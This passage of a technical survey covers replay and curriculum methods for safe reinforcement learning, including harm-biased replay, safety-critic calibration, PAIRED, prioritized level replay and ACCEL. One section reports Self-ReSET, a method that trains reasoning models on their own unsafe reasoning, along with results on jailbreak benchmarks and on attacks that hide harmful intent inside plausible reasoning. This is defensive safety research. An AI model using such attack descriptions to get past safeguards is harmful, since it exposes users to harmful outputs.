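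Szlak and Shamir prove that the Q-values converge if the replay probabilities converge, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and the agent keeps trying every action. At any moment, the mixture of real and replayed outcomes defines an altered world with its own correct Q-values. Each update moves the estimates towards those values, and the discount factor shrinks the remaining error. As the replay probabilities converge, the correct Q-values converge too, and the estimates approach them. When replay is prioritized by harm, the agent therefore learns the best policy for a world in which bad outcomes are more common than they really are.

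The proof weighs real outcomes against replayed ones as if every real step happened at the state and action in question. Most real steps happen elsewhere, so replay should have a stronger effect than the formula implies. The gap is largest for actions the agent has stopped choosing, because replay continues while real outcomes almost stop arriving, and the agent could become steadily more averse to those actions.

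The first experiment used a small grid in which risky moves gave a reward of +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4. Ordinary moves gave −1 and reaching the goal gave +150. A risky move is worth +20 on average, so ordinary Q-learning took the short route through the risky moves. With b = 5, replay of a risky move is almost always a replay of the −100. If replay supplies half of the updates, the move's average immediate reward across updates is about 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−100) = −40. This average falls below the −1 of an ordinary move once replay supplies more than 17.5% of the updates. The agent with biased replay took the longer route with steadier rewards.

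The second experiment was a walk beside a cliff, where 10% of moves went in a random direction and the penalty for falling was 12. Biased replay again produced a safer route, further from the edge. An older method that exaggerates negative TD errors succeeded on the first grid but not on the cliff, where it either walked along the edge or jumped off at once. A method that plans for the worst case succeeded on the cliff but failed to avoid the risky moves on the first grid, because only the rewards were random there and the method accounts only for randomness in movement. The evidence is limited to the routes each agent learned on two tiny grids, without failure rates or average returns.

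Szlak and Shamir's second theorem covers the case where one action accounts for nearly all the variance. If we ignore what happens afterwards, the agent gives up that action when the action's advantage over a steadier one is smaller than v times the gap between its average and worst rewards. For a risky move in the grid with v = 0.5, this threshold is 60. The theorem does not strictly cover the grid, because several risky moves share the variance there.

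In the earlier example of a 1% chance of losing 100, PER's estimate with a squared loss starts at −3.3 and returns to the true −1 as its weights anneal. If biased replay supplies half of the updates, the estimate stays at about −50, so the agent would give up 50 points to avoid an expected loss of one. Only biased replay is consistently cautious, because PER's early bias also inflates rare gains, whereas biased replay would value a 1% chance of winning 100 at 0.5 instead of 1.

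The designer controls this caution through v. But the priority measures the spread of the rewards, which is not quite the same as harm. An action that gives a reward of either 0 or 100 has the same variance as one that gives either −100 or 0, and the agent may avoid the first action in favour of a certain reward of 10, although nobody could be hurt.

### Self-ReSET: restarting a language model from its own unsafe reasoning

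*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied replay to reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Such a model may start reasoning towards helping with a harmful request and then fail to correct itself.

During training, a separate guard model labels each token (a word or piece of a word) according to whether the reasoning so far is safe. If two tokens in a row are not safe, the system cuts the text at the first unsafe one and stores the request with the partial reasoning. The buffer holds 256 of these and discards the oldest when it is full. The model has to continue from the stored unsafe reasoning, and it gets ordinary requests only when the buffer is empty. It earns a reward of 1 for a safe answer to a harmful request, or for a safe and helpful answer to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. Continuations that start from the buffer never go back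 into it, which prevents errors from piling up.

This buffer is closer to the saved starting states of 2018 than to a two-buffer scheme, because it supplies situations from which the model produces new behaviour every time. It holds only 256 entries, or four training steps' worth of requests, so it isn't a long-term memory. Zhang and colleagues want old failures to disappear from it so that the model practises on the ones it currently has.

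The table compares Self-ReSET with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, DAPO, without the buffer, on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. WildJailbreak and Fortress contain requests designed to get around a model's safeguards, and their scores are the percentage of safe responses. The last two columns give the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | WildJailbreak, DAPO | Self-ReSET | Fortress, DAPO | Self-ReSET | Harmless, DAPO | Self-ReSET |
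|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.5 | 91.3 | 66.4 | 82.4 | 95.2 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 87.8 | 94.6 | 74.2 | 87.7 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8 | 95.1 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 |

After training, mathematics scores stayed about the same or rose slightly, and the models did not refuse harmless requests markedly more often. The two DeepSeek models improved little or not at all on openly harmful requests, which DAPO already handled fairly well. Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks that hide the harmful purpose inside plausible reasoning. Safe responses rose from 3% to 23.5% for the Qwen-based model and from 1% to 37% for the Llama-based one, so both still failed most of the time.

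This is the best-controlled test of a harm buffer among these studies, because the baseline used the same algorithm, reward and training requests. The baseline also trained longer, with six passes through the data against three for Self-ReSET. Another baseline, RECAP, started half of its training examples from a fixed set of flawed reasoning, and Self-ReSET beat it on every jailbreak test. This suggests that a model learns better from its own recent failures than from someone else's, although Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild RECAP themselves. They did not vary the size of the buffer or the rule for emptying it.

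### Who decides what counts as harm

In the robot study, the simulator detected falls automatically, so no one had to label them. In the human-intervention study, each label took about 0.1 seconds because the overseer only had to see whether the agent had touched an obstacle. Collecting enough labels still took three hours for the simple tasks and five for the ant robot, or roughly 110,000 and 180,000 labels at that speed. To get enough catastrophes to label, Xu and colleagues hid the penalties from the agent so that it would not learn to avoid obstacles too soon, and sometimes started it next to one. Few operators of real machines could do either. Harder judgments, such as whether a car was following too closely, would also take longer.

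Self-ReSET avoids this work by using the guard model, but it then inherits the guard's errors. Zhang and colleagues compared the guard's judgments with those of another language model, GPT-4o, on 2,935 pieces of partial reasoning. GPT-4o agreed with 94.2% of the guard's unsafe flags. The guard also missed 904 pieces, about 35% of those GPT-4o judged unsafe, so some kinds of failure may rarely reach the buffer.

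The 94.2% depends on the sample, in which about 88% of the pieces were unsafe. By the same figures, the guard wrongly flagged around 30% of the safe pieces. If only half of the sample had been unsafe, about 68% of the guard's flags would have been right. As training makes unsafe reasoning rarer, a growing share of the buffer could be harmless reasoning.

### Too few failures, replayed too often

Sampling at a fixed ratio can mean replaying a few examples thousands of times. If the unsafe buffer holds 1,000 transitions and each batch draws 256 of them, the agent trains on each one about 25,600 times in 100,000 updates, compared with about eight times for each transition in DQN. A network could memorize those crashes, including where the obstacle was, and still fail to recognize a new one. Neither two-buffer study tests for this, for example by holding back some failures and checking whether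 the critic detects them.

A small memory can be enough if it is varied. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) trained agents on a sequence of tasks lasting 900 million frames and compared buffers of 450 million, 50 million and 5 million frames. A procedure called reservoir sampling kept each buffer a uniform random sample of everything seen so far. All three sizes largely prevented forgetting, and only the smallest showed a slight loss. But 5 million frames is far more than most agents collect from failures, and those frames covered whole tasks instead of a handful of accidents.

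Reservoir sampling would suit an unsafe buffer that has to retain old kinds of failure, but it would also keep many early mistakes, since an untrained agent fails most often. A fixed ratio of safe to unsafe samples controls how many failures the agent sees but not which ones, so common early failures can crowd out a rare one that a skilled agent might still have.

### Predictors that overstate risk

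A safety predictor is calibrated if, among the states to which it gives a 10% risk, about 10% really lead to failure. Training on oversampled failures breaks this even if the network fits its training data perfectly. Let π be the true share of unsafe examples and u their share of each batch. The predictor then multiplies the odds of failure in every state by

[u/(1 − u)] / [π/(1 − π)]

If 1% of states are really unsafe and batches are 80% unsafe, the factor is 4 × 99 = 396. The effect on individual predictions is large:

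| True risk in a state | Predicted, batches 50% unsafe | Predicted, batches 80% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 28% |
| 1% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 92% | 98% |

If 80% of the states in training batches are unsafe, an alarm set to sound at a predicted risk of 50% would sound at a true risk of 0.25%. The error also changes during training. If the robot improves until only 0.1% of states are unsafe, the factor by which the model overestimates the odds of harm rises to 3,996, and the same alarm sounds at a true risk of 0.025%.

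Ju and colleagues argue that replaying old failures helps keep their critic calibrated. Replay does protect the critic from forgetting that failures exist, but by this calculation, the critic should overstate risk if nothing corrects for the 80% share. Their lower weight on distant failures offsets some of that. Their higher rate of false alarms fits the prediction, but the critic's other cautious features could also explain it. They report how often the critic is wrong and how early it warns, but neither they nor the other studies of harm-based replay covered here check whether the critic's probabilities match observed failure rates.

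The inflation multiplies every state's estimated risk by the same factor, so the ranking of states by risk does not change. A designer who only needs to know which action is safest is unaffected, and one who needs an alarm can set its threshold using data in which failures occur at their natural rate. The inflated probabilities are a problem when someone reads them as a forecast or weighs them against the drawbacks of slowing down. The robot's filter compares the critic's output with a fixed margin, so inflated risk has the same effect as a larger margin and the filter intervenes more often.

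The designer can correct for this by weighting the training examples to restore the true proportions (here, 0.0125 for unsafe examples and 4.95 for safe ones), or by training without weights and dividing the predicted odds by 396 afterwards. Both methods require the true failure rate. Dividing the odds also assumes that the stored failures resemble current ones, which is doubtful if the buffer is full of failures from early in training. The designer could check the corrected predictions against recent experience sampled at its natural rate, but the sample has to be large enough to contain some failures.

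Overstating risk can also be deliberate. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic on a single buffer without oversampling failures. It adds a term to the critic's loss that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy favours, relative to actions already in the buffer. This makes the agent more cautious mainly about actions it has not tried, whereas oversampling failures inflates the estimated risk everywhere. The paper reports up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures during training than earlier safe exploration methods.

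Their agent rejects an action if its estimated risk is above a threshold, which they calculate from the failure rate the designer allows and the rate in recent episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, an allowed rate of 10% and a recent rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.0005. A critic with its odds inflated 396 times would put nearly every action above that. The agent would then almost always fall back on the least risky action it had sampled, and the threshold would no longer connect its behaviour to a real failure rate.

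## How do PAIRED and prioritized level replay find environments where the agent falls short?

PER and the harm-based buffers choose among stored transitions, while PAIRED and PLR choose among whole levels. After skidding off an icy bend, an agent trained on whole levels drives the same road again from the start, including the stretch where it should have braked, and its current policy produces new experience each time. PER favors transitions with large prediction errors, whereas PAIRED and PLR favor levels with high regret.

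*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED and the wider idea of unsupervised environment design. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze or the friction of a road, and a teacher process sets those parameters to suit the agent's current ability. Dennis and colleagues hoped this would bring up troublesome cases before deployment, without anyone having to list them first. Prioritized level replay (PLR), robust PLR and ACCEL followed by 2022, and together with PAIRED they are the founding work of the field.

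### Three levels and their regret

The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

regret(π, θ) = V^θ(π*) − V^θ(π)

where V^θ is the average return on that level and π* is the policy that does best there. Here are three levels that an agent might meet:

| Level | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash that no policy could prevent | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| A rare crash that braking would prevent | 10 | −100 | 110 |
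| A hard but harmless maze | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A teacher that looked for the lowest return would rate the two crashes equally. Regret is higher for the avoidable crash, because the agent can still learn to prevent it. A search for high regret will not find the unavoidable crash, though it is still a hazard and the designer may want to fit better brakes or close the road.

Regret also stays high when the agent keeps making a mistake that it has learned to predict. PER gives no extra replay to a crash that the agent expects, but if the agent keeps crashing at the avoidable bend, its regret there is still 110. The regret estimates that the methods use in practice do not always stay high in such cases.

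Regret ranks levels by harm only if the reward reflects harm. In the table, the avoidable crash has 110 times the regret of the maze because the designer set the crash penalty at −100. If rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, as in DQN, the best return on the crash level becomes 1 and the agent's becomes −1, so the regret is 2, compared with 1 for the maze. If the reward for reaching the maze's exit were 1,000, the maze would have the highest regret of the three. And if a delivery robot earned the full reward while knocking people over, its regret would be zero, because the reward leaves out the harm.

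### Minimax regret

A minimax regret policy makes its largest regret over all levels as small as possible:

π = argmin over π of [ max over θ of regret(π, θ) ]

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951 for decisions where nobody knows the probabilities of the outcomes. Dennis and colleagues match other ways of choosing levels to other rules for such decisions. Domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, corresponds to Laplace's principle of treating every possibility as equally likely. Training against the worst possible level corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the policy whose worst return is highest.

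The earlier precaution lowers the return by 5 and prevents a hazard that would lower it by 1,000. Suppose the agent cannot tell in advance whether a level contains the hazard.

| Policy | Regret on an ordinary level | Regret on a hazardous level | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Skip the precaution | 0 | 995 | 995 |

The minimax regret choice is to take the precaution. If the agent can choose at random, skipping the precaution in one episode out of 200 on average slightly lowers its largest average regret, to 4.975.

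A teacher that maximizes regret against this agent also settles on a mixture, in which 0.5% of levels are hazardous. At that rate, skipping the precaution loses 5 on average, the same as taking it, so the agent gains nothing by switching. The teacher's rate depends on the losses from the precaution and the hazard, not on how common the hazard really is. The teacher therefore shows the hazard five times too often if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and four times too rarely if it is 1 in 50. Regret-based training does not always oversample hazards, although in this example the agent takes the precaution at either rate.

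### PAIRED: one generator and two agents

Nobody usually knows the best achievable return on a new level, so PAIRED estimates it with a second agent. The agent that the designer wants to train is the protagonist, and the second agent is the antagonist. A third network, the generator, builds the levels. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator sets the free parameters. In the maze experiments, it worked on a 15 × 15 grid, placing the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks, one at a time.
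2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive this regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three then update their policies.

If the antagonist's returns are 0, 0.4 and 0.7 and the protagonist's are 0, 0 and 0.3, the estimated regret is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

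Earlier methods rewarded a generator for lowering the agent's return. The surest way to do that in a maze is to wall off the goal, but the agent learns nothing from a maze it cannot solve. PAIRED's antagonist removes this incentive, because both agents score 0 in an unsolvable maze and the generator gets no reward. To get a reward, the generator has to build a level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot.

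Among those levels, the generator often earns the most reward from the easiest. The maze reward for reaching the goal shrinks with the number of steps taken, from nearly 1 to 0.1 at the time limit. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that finishes in 25 steps earns 0.91, and one that needs 200 steps earns 0.28. If the protagonist fails both mazes, the generator earns over three times as much from the short one. As the protagonist learns to solve short mazes, the generator has to build harder ones.

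Dennis and colleagues also tried training only the generator on regret and giving the two agents the ordinary maze reward. This led to more complex behaviour, probably because each agent's regret depends on the other's performance, which it can neither see nor control. Their published test results on new mazes still come from agents trained on regret.

### What the guarantee covers

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues prove that if PAIRED reaches one, and the generator and antagonist are together making their best joint reply to the protagonist, then the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy. The proof treats the generator and antagonist as a single player that gains exactly what the protagonist loses. A classic theorem shows that in such two-player games, the protagonist's equilibrium strategy minimizes its worst-case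 loss.

Without the condition about a joint reply, the paper proves only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist and bring the regret to zero, so at equilibrium the regret cannot be positive on any level. But the antagonist may be a poor benchmark. If both agents skid off the icy bend, both score −100 and the estimated regret is 0, although a driver who braked would have earned 10. The generator then gets no reward for building icy bends. There is also no proof that the three networks reach an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents at once may not converge.

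Another theorem covers tasks where every return falls into one of two groups, success or failure, and the gap between the groups is wider than the range of returns within either group. If some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, minimax regret picks a policy that does the same. The paper gives an example with five levels. Policy A earns 75 on all of them, and each of five other policies earns 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, with a different failure for each. Under domain randomization, the other policies look better because they average 80, but their largest regret is 100, compared with 25 for A.

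If the agent may instead pick one of the five specialists at random at the start of each episode, it averages 80 on every level and its largest regret is 20, which is lower than A's. This agent fails in one episode out of five, although a policy that never fails was available. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that returns fall into the two groups, whereas a random mixture can average anything in between. A designer who needs success every time would have to penalize failure much more heavily. If each failure scored −1,000, the mixture would average −120 and A's largest regret would be lower.

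### Mazes and a hopping robot

PAIRED's main test was on mazes that people had designed and that the agents had never seen. These are the percentages of attempts that ended at the goal on the two hardest, with ten attempts for each of five training runs:

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |
| Generator rewarded for failure | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

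All the methods did well on simple layouts with more or fewer blocks than in training, so the advantage appeared only where the agent had to navigate long corridors.

The second test is closer to a physical hazard. A simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward while an adversary applied extra torque to its joints. The adversary's strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's over 300 rounds. At full strength, an adversary trained only to lower the robot's return drove that return to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible, and after training its robot coped better with changes in mass and friction.

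The original maze comparison between PAIRED and domain randomization was uneven. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the domain randomization baseline placed at most 25 blocks, while PAIRED's generator could place 50. When they gave both methods 50 blocks, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization, because random mazes with that many blocks already had enough structure to learn from. PAIRED's advantage may therefore depend on how rarely a random generator produces useful levels. Random generators would rarely produce levels with rare hazards, but neither experiment measures hazards.

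### Why the generator is hard to train

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, examined why PAIRED often does worse than its theory suggests. The generator makes dozens of choices before it gets any reward, so it is hard to tell which walls in a maze led to that reward. The two agents also keep changing, so a design that earned a high reward earlier in training may earn nothing later.

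PAIRED has two common failures. In the first, the generator stops exploring and keeps building a narrow range of levels. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, its levels became sparser as training went on. In the second, the protagonist falls behind the antagonist and never recovers. On a car racing task, the generator found tracks where the antagonist did better, and the protagonist's returns levelled off. The tracks then became simpler, but the gap remained. After five million steps, the protagonist still could not drive plain round tracks that the antagonist drove easily.

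The racing failure is awkward for the theory because the teacher did what it was rewarded for, and regret on those round tracks was high. But high regret means only that a better policy exists, and the protagonist may have no practical way to learn that policy from the level it is given.

Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. They gave the generator and both agents an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping their choices varied, and they used behavioural cloning to train the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. On mazes limited to 25 blocks, the average success rates on 12 test mazes over five runs were as follows, with Robust PLR, which does not train a generator, included for comparison.

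| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| With behavioural cloning | 18% |
| With entropy bonus | 45% |
| With both | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

Behavioural cloning on its own did not help here, and on the mazes with up to 60 blocks the entropy bonus alone worked best. In car racing, the best version made the two agents imitate each other and clearly beat robust PLR. PAIRED can therefore compete, but the right fix differed across the three tasks, so a designer would have to search for one on a new task.

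### Prioritized level replay

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) presents a method, PLR, that does not train a generator. It needs only a simulator that can rebuild a level from an identifier, such as its random seed. Before each episode, PLR either draws a new level or replays one from its list of past levels. The list stores each level's identifier, score and time of last visit, but no transitions, so replaying a level means playing it again with the current policy.

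The score comes from the TD errors in the latest episode. At each step, PLR adds up the errors from that step onwards, shrinking later ones by a factor γλ, where λ is a second discount between 0 and 1. It then averages the absolute values:

score = (1/T) Σ_t | Σ_{k ≥ t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k |

T is the length of the episode. Suppose an episode has three steps, the only error is −10 at the last step, and γλ is 0.9. The three sums are −8.1, −9 and −10, so the score, their average magnitude, is about 9. An unexpected late crash therefore raises the score by increasing the size of the sum at every step, including the steps where the agent could have acted differently.

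Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel expect this score to pick levels at the edge of the agent's ability. The errors are small on levels that are far too hard, where the agent always fails and soon predicts failure, and on levels it has mastered, where it predicts success. They are largest in between, where the agent sometimes succeeds. The original PLR is closer to PER than to PAIRED because its score measures surprise. A later paper made the link to regret.

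PLR then ranks the levels by score and gives each one a weight of (1/rank) raised to the power 1/temperature. It divides each weight by the sum of the weights to get a probability P_S. At the temperature of 0.1 that worked best on video games, the exponent is 10, so the top level gets a weight of 1 and the second gets less than 0.001. The top level gets 99.9% of the draws based on score until a new visit changes its rank.

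The other part of the replay distribution keeps PLR from repeating one level endlessly. A level's staleness is the number of episodes since the agent last played it. P_C is a level's staleness divided by the total staleness of all levels, and PLR mixes the two distributions:

P_replay = (1 − ρ) · P_S + ρ · P_C

The staleness coefficient ρ sets the share of draws based on age. With the settings that the method later used for mazes, a temperature of 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, a list of three levels might look like this:

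| Rank by score | Episodes since last visit | P_S | P_C | P_replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 790 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.25 |

The level with the lowest score is twice as likely to come up as the second-ranked one, because its score is the most out of date. PER has no such mechanism for its outdated priorities. Sampling stale levels also protects against forgetting. With 200 training levels and ρ = 0.1, each level is replayed for staleness about once every 2,000 replays, however well the agent does on it. If the agent has started to crash again on a level it once mastered, that replay will raise the level's score.

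This protection is weaker when the supply of levels is unlimited, because PLR then keeps a buffer of fixed size. When the buffer is full, PLR replaces the stored level with the lowest replay probability if the new level has a higher score. A hazardous level that the agent has learned to handle has a low score, so it is among the first that PLR replaces. Staleness raises the level's replay probability, but this delays replacement only while some other level has a lower probability.

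### Results on Procgen and MiniGrid

The main test used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their levels automatically. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps and then played levels that they had never seen. With uniform sampling set at 100%, these were the average test returns over ten runs:

| Method | Normalized test return |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 100% |
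| PLR | 128% |
| UCB-DrAC, which alters the training images | 130% |
| UCB-DrAC with PLR | 176% |

PLR gave a statistically significant gain on 10 of the 16 games. The gains disappeared without staleness and with staleness alone, so both parts of the mixture are necessary. Other scores, such as how uncertain the agent was about its actions, helped on some games and hurt on others.

On MiniGrid, a family of simple grid worlds, the levels have known difficulties that PLR was not given. Its replay moved towards harder levels as the agent improved. In one environment, PLR with 6,000 training levels beat uniform sampling with access to all of the roughly four billion levels. In another, the two methods were about equal, at 0.81 and 0.80. Each result comes from three or four runs.

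The Procgen test measures how well an agent learns general skills from few levels, which is what prioritized level replay was built to improve. An average over ordinary test levels gives little information about rare levels where failure is serious. An agent could raise its average by 28% and still fail on the same one level in a thousand.

### Robust PLR: scoring new levels without training on them

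Jiang, Dennis and colleagues connected PLR to the theory behind PAIRED. They describe training as a game with two teachers, one that creates new levels and one that chooses which past levels to replay. In PLR, the first teacher draws levels at random, and the second can maximize regret if given a suitable score.

Let p be the share of training that uses the regret-maximizing teacher, and 1 − p the share that uses random levels. At equilibrium, they prove, the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the minimum by at most

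2(1 − p) × (highest possible return − lowest possible return)

With the usual p of 0.5, this bound equals the full range of returns, so it guarantees nothing. At p = 0.95, the bound is a tenth of the range. At p = 1, it is zero, and the agent follows a minimax regret policy.

An example from the paper shows how random levels pull the agent away, here with a top return of 100 and p = 0.5. There are two unusual levels and hundreds of ordinary ones:

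| Policy | Unusual level 1 | Unusual level 2 | Each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in level 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist in level 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Compromise for level 1 | 52 | 0 | 26 |
| Compromise for level 2 | 0 | 52 | 26 |

An agent that picks one of the two specialists at random has a regret of 50 on each unusual level, and no policy can have a lower maximum regret. But if half of the training uses ordinary levels, a specialist averages about 25 and a compromise averages 26, so the agent learns to choose between the compromises. These earn an average of 26 on each unusual level. The agent gains about one point on average in training, but its maximum regret rises from 50 to 74.

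Robust PLR removes this pull. The agent still plays new random levels so that the algorithm can score them, but it updates its policy only on replayed levels. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since the agent improves by training on less data. They also replaced PLR's score, which counts the agent's prediction errors in both directions, with two closer estimates of regret. One averages only the errors where the agent did better than it had predicted. The other subtracts the agent's predicted value from the highest return it has achieved on the level.

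The tests used eight mazes and 20 copies of real Formula 1 tracks, none of which the agents had seen in training. Each figure is an average over ten runs. REPAIRED adds replay to PAIRED's generator and trains agents only on replayed levels.

| Method | Return on test mazes | Return on Formula 1 tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
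| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

On the tracks, robust PLR beat PLR by a wide margin with the same driving experience and half as many updates. On the mazes, the difference of 0.1 was about the size of the uncertainty. When the researchers gave robust PLR twice as much experience to match the number of updates, its return rose to 0.7 and the difference became statistically significant. The extra experience may be easy to collect in a simulator, but on a physical machine, half of the driving, including any crashes on new levels, would not train the agent.

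Robust PLR also had a higher minimum return over ten attempts on many of the tracks. This is the experiments' closest test of the worst case, although a slow lap and a dangerous one could produce the same low score.

As with PAIRED, the paper proves what holds at an equilibrium but not that training reaches one. The guarantee also assumes that the teacher can find the levels with the highest regret. Robust PLR searches for them at random and can replay only the levels it has found. If the generator produces an icy bend in 1 level out of 100,000 and the agent plays 50,000 new levels, there is a 61% chance that the agent never sees an icy bend.

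### ACCEL: editing levels that already work

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which keeps the robust PLR buffer but replaces part of the random search with small changes to levels that already have high regret. After the agent trains on a replayed level, ACCEL edits that level, for example by adding or removing a few walls or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited level without updating its policy, and ACCEL stores the level if its estimated regret is high enough. It also rescores the original level.

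By mutating a level one change at a time over many rounds, ACCEL can turn an empty room into an intricate maze. Earlier evolutionary methods also built levels by mutation but needed hand-written rules to keep the levels useful. POET, for example, discarded any walking course on which the agent's return fell outside a range of 50 to 300. ACCEL filters levels by regret instead, so nobody has to choose such a range for each new task.

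ACCEL started with empty rooms and edited them, and soon trained on mazes with more blocks and longer solutions than those PLR found by placing 0 to 60 blocks at random. After 20,000 updates, its average success rate on unseen mazes, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results, was close to 100%, compared with less than 80% for robust PLR. Parker-Holder and colleagues estimated an 80.2% probability that ACCEL improves on robust PLR.

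The method assumes that regret changes smoothly, so that a level close to a high-regret level probably has high regret too. This is plausible for mazes, where one more wall makes the route slightly longer, but less so for some hazards. Suppose a crash happens only when ice, darkness, a bend, a slope and worn tyres occur together, and each has an independent 1 in 10 chance of appearing in a random level. All five appear in 1 level out of 100,000. Editing could add them one by one, but only if each partial combination causes enough regret to stay in the buffer. If combinations of up to four conditions are harmless, regret can't guide the search, and the algorithm finds the full combination only by luck. If each added condition makes the agent perform a little worse, editing could reach the dangerous combination far sooner than random search.

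ACCEL also needs a rule for choosing which levels to edit. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes a "hard" criterion, which favours levels with high regret minus return. For the three levels at the start, that value is 210 for the avoidable crash, 100 for the unavoidable one and 1 for the maze. Subtracting the return partly restores the preference for levels where the agent cannot do well, which regret was meant to remove. The harm is limited because the algorithm edits only replayed levels, and an unavoidable crash should not stay in the buffer if the regret estimate is accurate.

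### Why none of these methods corrects the level frequencies

PAIRED, PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL change how often the agent meets each level, and none of them uses importance weights to recover the original distribution. In contrast, OFFER weights its episodes to recover the real-world average, and PER weights its updates to match uniform sampling from its buffer.

This fits the minimax aim, because the largest regret over all levels depends on which levels are possible, not how common they are. In the precaution example, the agent takes the precaution whether the hazard occurs once in 1,000 episodes or once in a million. Importance weights would restore the true frequency and change the target to the average return, so at a rate of 1 in 1,000 the agent would skip the precaution. In the theory of Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, full correction would have the same effect as training on random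 levels alone, which is where their bound is loosest. Robust PLR instead removes the original distribution from training.

Minimax methods require the designer to know which hazards are possible, which is often easier to find out than how likely they are, as average-return methods require. But the results then depend heavily on which hazards the designer includes. If the level space includes a hazard with a one-in-a-million chance, the agent in the example loses 5 per episode to avoid an average loss of 0.001. If the designer leaves a hazard out, the guarantee does not cover it. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues warn that the choice of free parameters is a possible point of failure, and that their methods cannot be expected to produce robust agents if the levels do not match the setting where people will use the agents.

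Leaving out the weights causes another problem when the agent cannot see the feature that makes a level dangerous, such as invisible ice. The agent then has to guess how likely that feature is from the levels it trained on. A later variant, SAMPLR, corrects the frequencies of these hidden features but leaves the rest of the curriculum uncorrected.

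## How well do the scores used in practice measure regret?

The best achievable return on a level is usually unknown. PAIRED uses a second agent's return in its place, while PLR and ACCEL estimate regret from the agent's own returns and predictions. These estimates take little compute, but they can be badly wrong on levels where the agent always fails or fails unexpectedly.

### Three scores on one icy bend

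For each step t, the first PLR adds up the discounted TD errors from that step to the end of the episode. Call this sum A_t. A positive A_t means that the rest of the episode went better than the agent predicted, and a negative one means that it went worse. The scores are:

- **Absolute value error**, used in the first PLR: (1/T) Σ_t |A_t|
- **Positive value loss (PVL)**: (1/T) Σ_t max(A_t, 0)
- **Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC)**: (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t)), where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level

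In the avoidable crash from the previous section, braking gives a return of 10 and crashing gives −100. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that the whole return arrives at the last step, that γ and λ are 1, and that the agent's prediction stays the same throughout the episode. A_t is then the return minus the prediction. The last two rows are averages over many episodes.

| Agent's record on the icy bend | True regret | Absolute value error | PVL | MaxMC |
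|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes on its first visit, having predicted 10 | 110 | 110 | 0 | −110 |
| Always crashes and predicts it | 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes half the time, predicts its average return | 55 | 55 | 27.5 | 55 |
| Crashes once in 100 attempts, predicts its average return | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Positive value loss (PVL) counts only the steps where things went better than expected, so an unexpected disaster adds nothing to the level's score. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) does worse on the first visit, because the agent's best return on the level is the return from the crash, and the level with the new hazard goes to the bottom of the ranking.

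Once the agent expects to crash, all three scores are zero, as they would be for a crash that no policy could prevent. The same happens in a maze that the agent has never solved. The agent's best return and its predicted return are both 0, so MaxMC estimates a regret of 0 even if there is a short route to the exit.

MaxMC equals the true regret in the last two rows because the agent has braked successfully at least once and predicts its average return correctly. MaxMC also assumes that the best return did not depend on luck. If a level gives a 1% chance of a return of 100 and otherwise returns 0, one win sets R_max to 100, and the estimated regret stays at 99 even though no policy could average more than 1.

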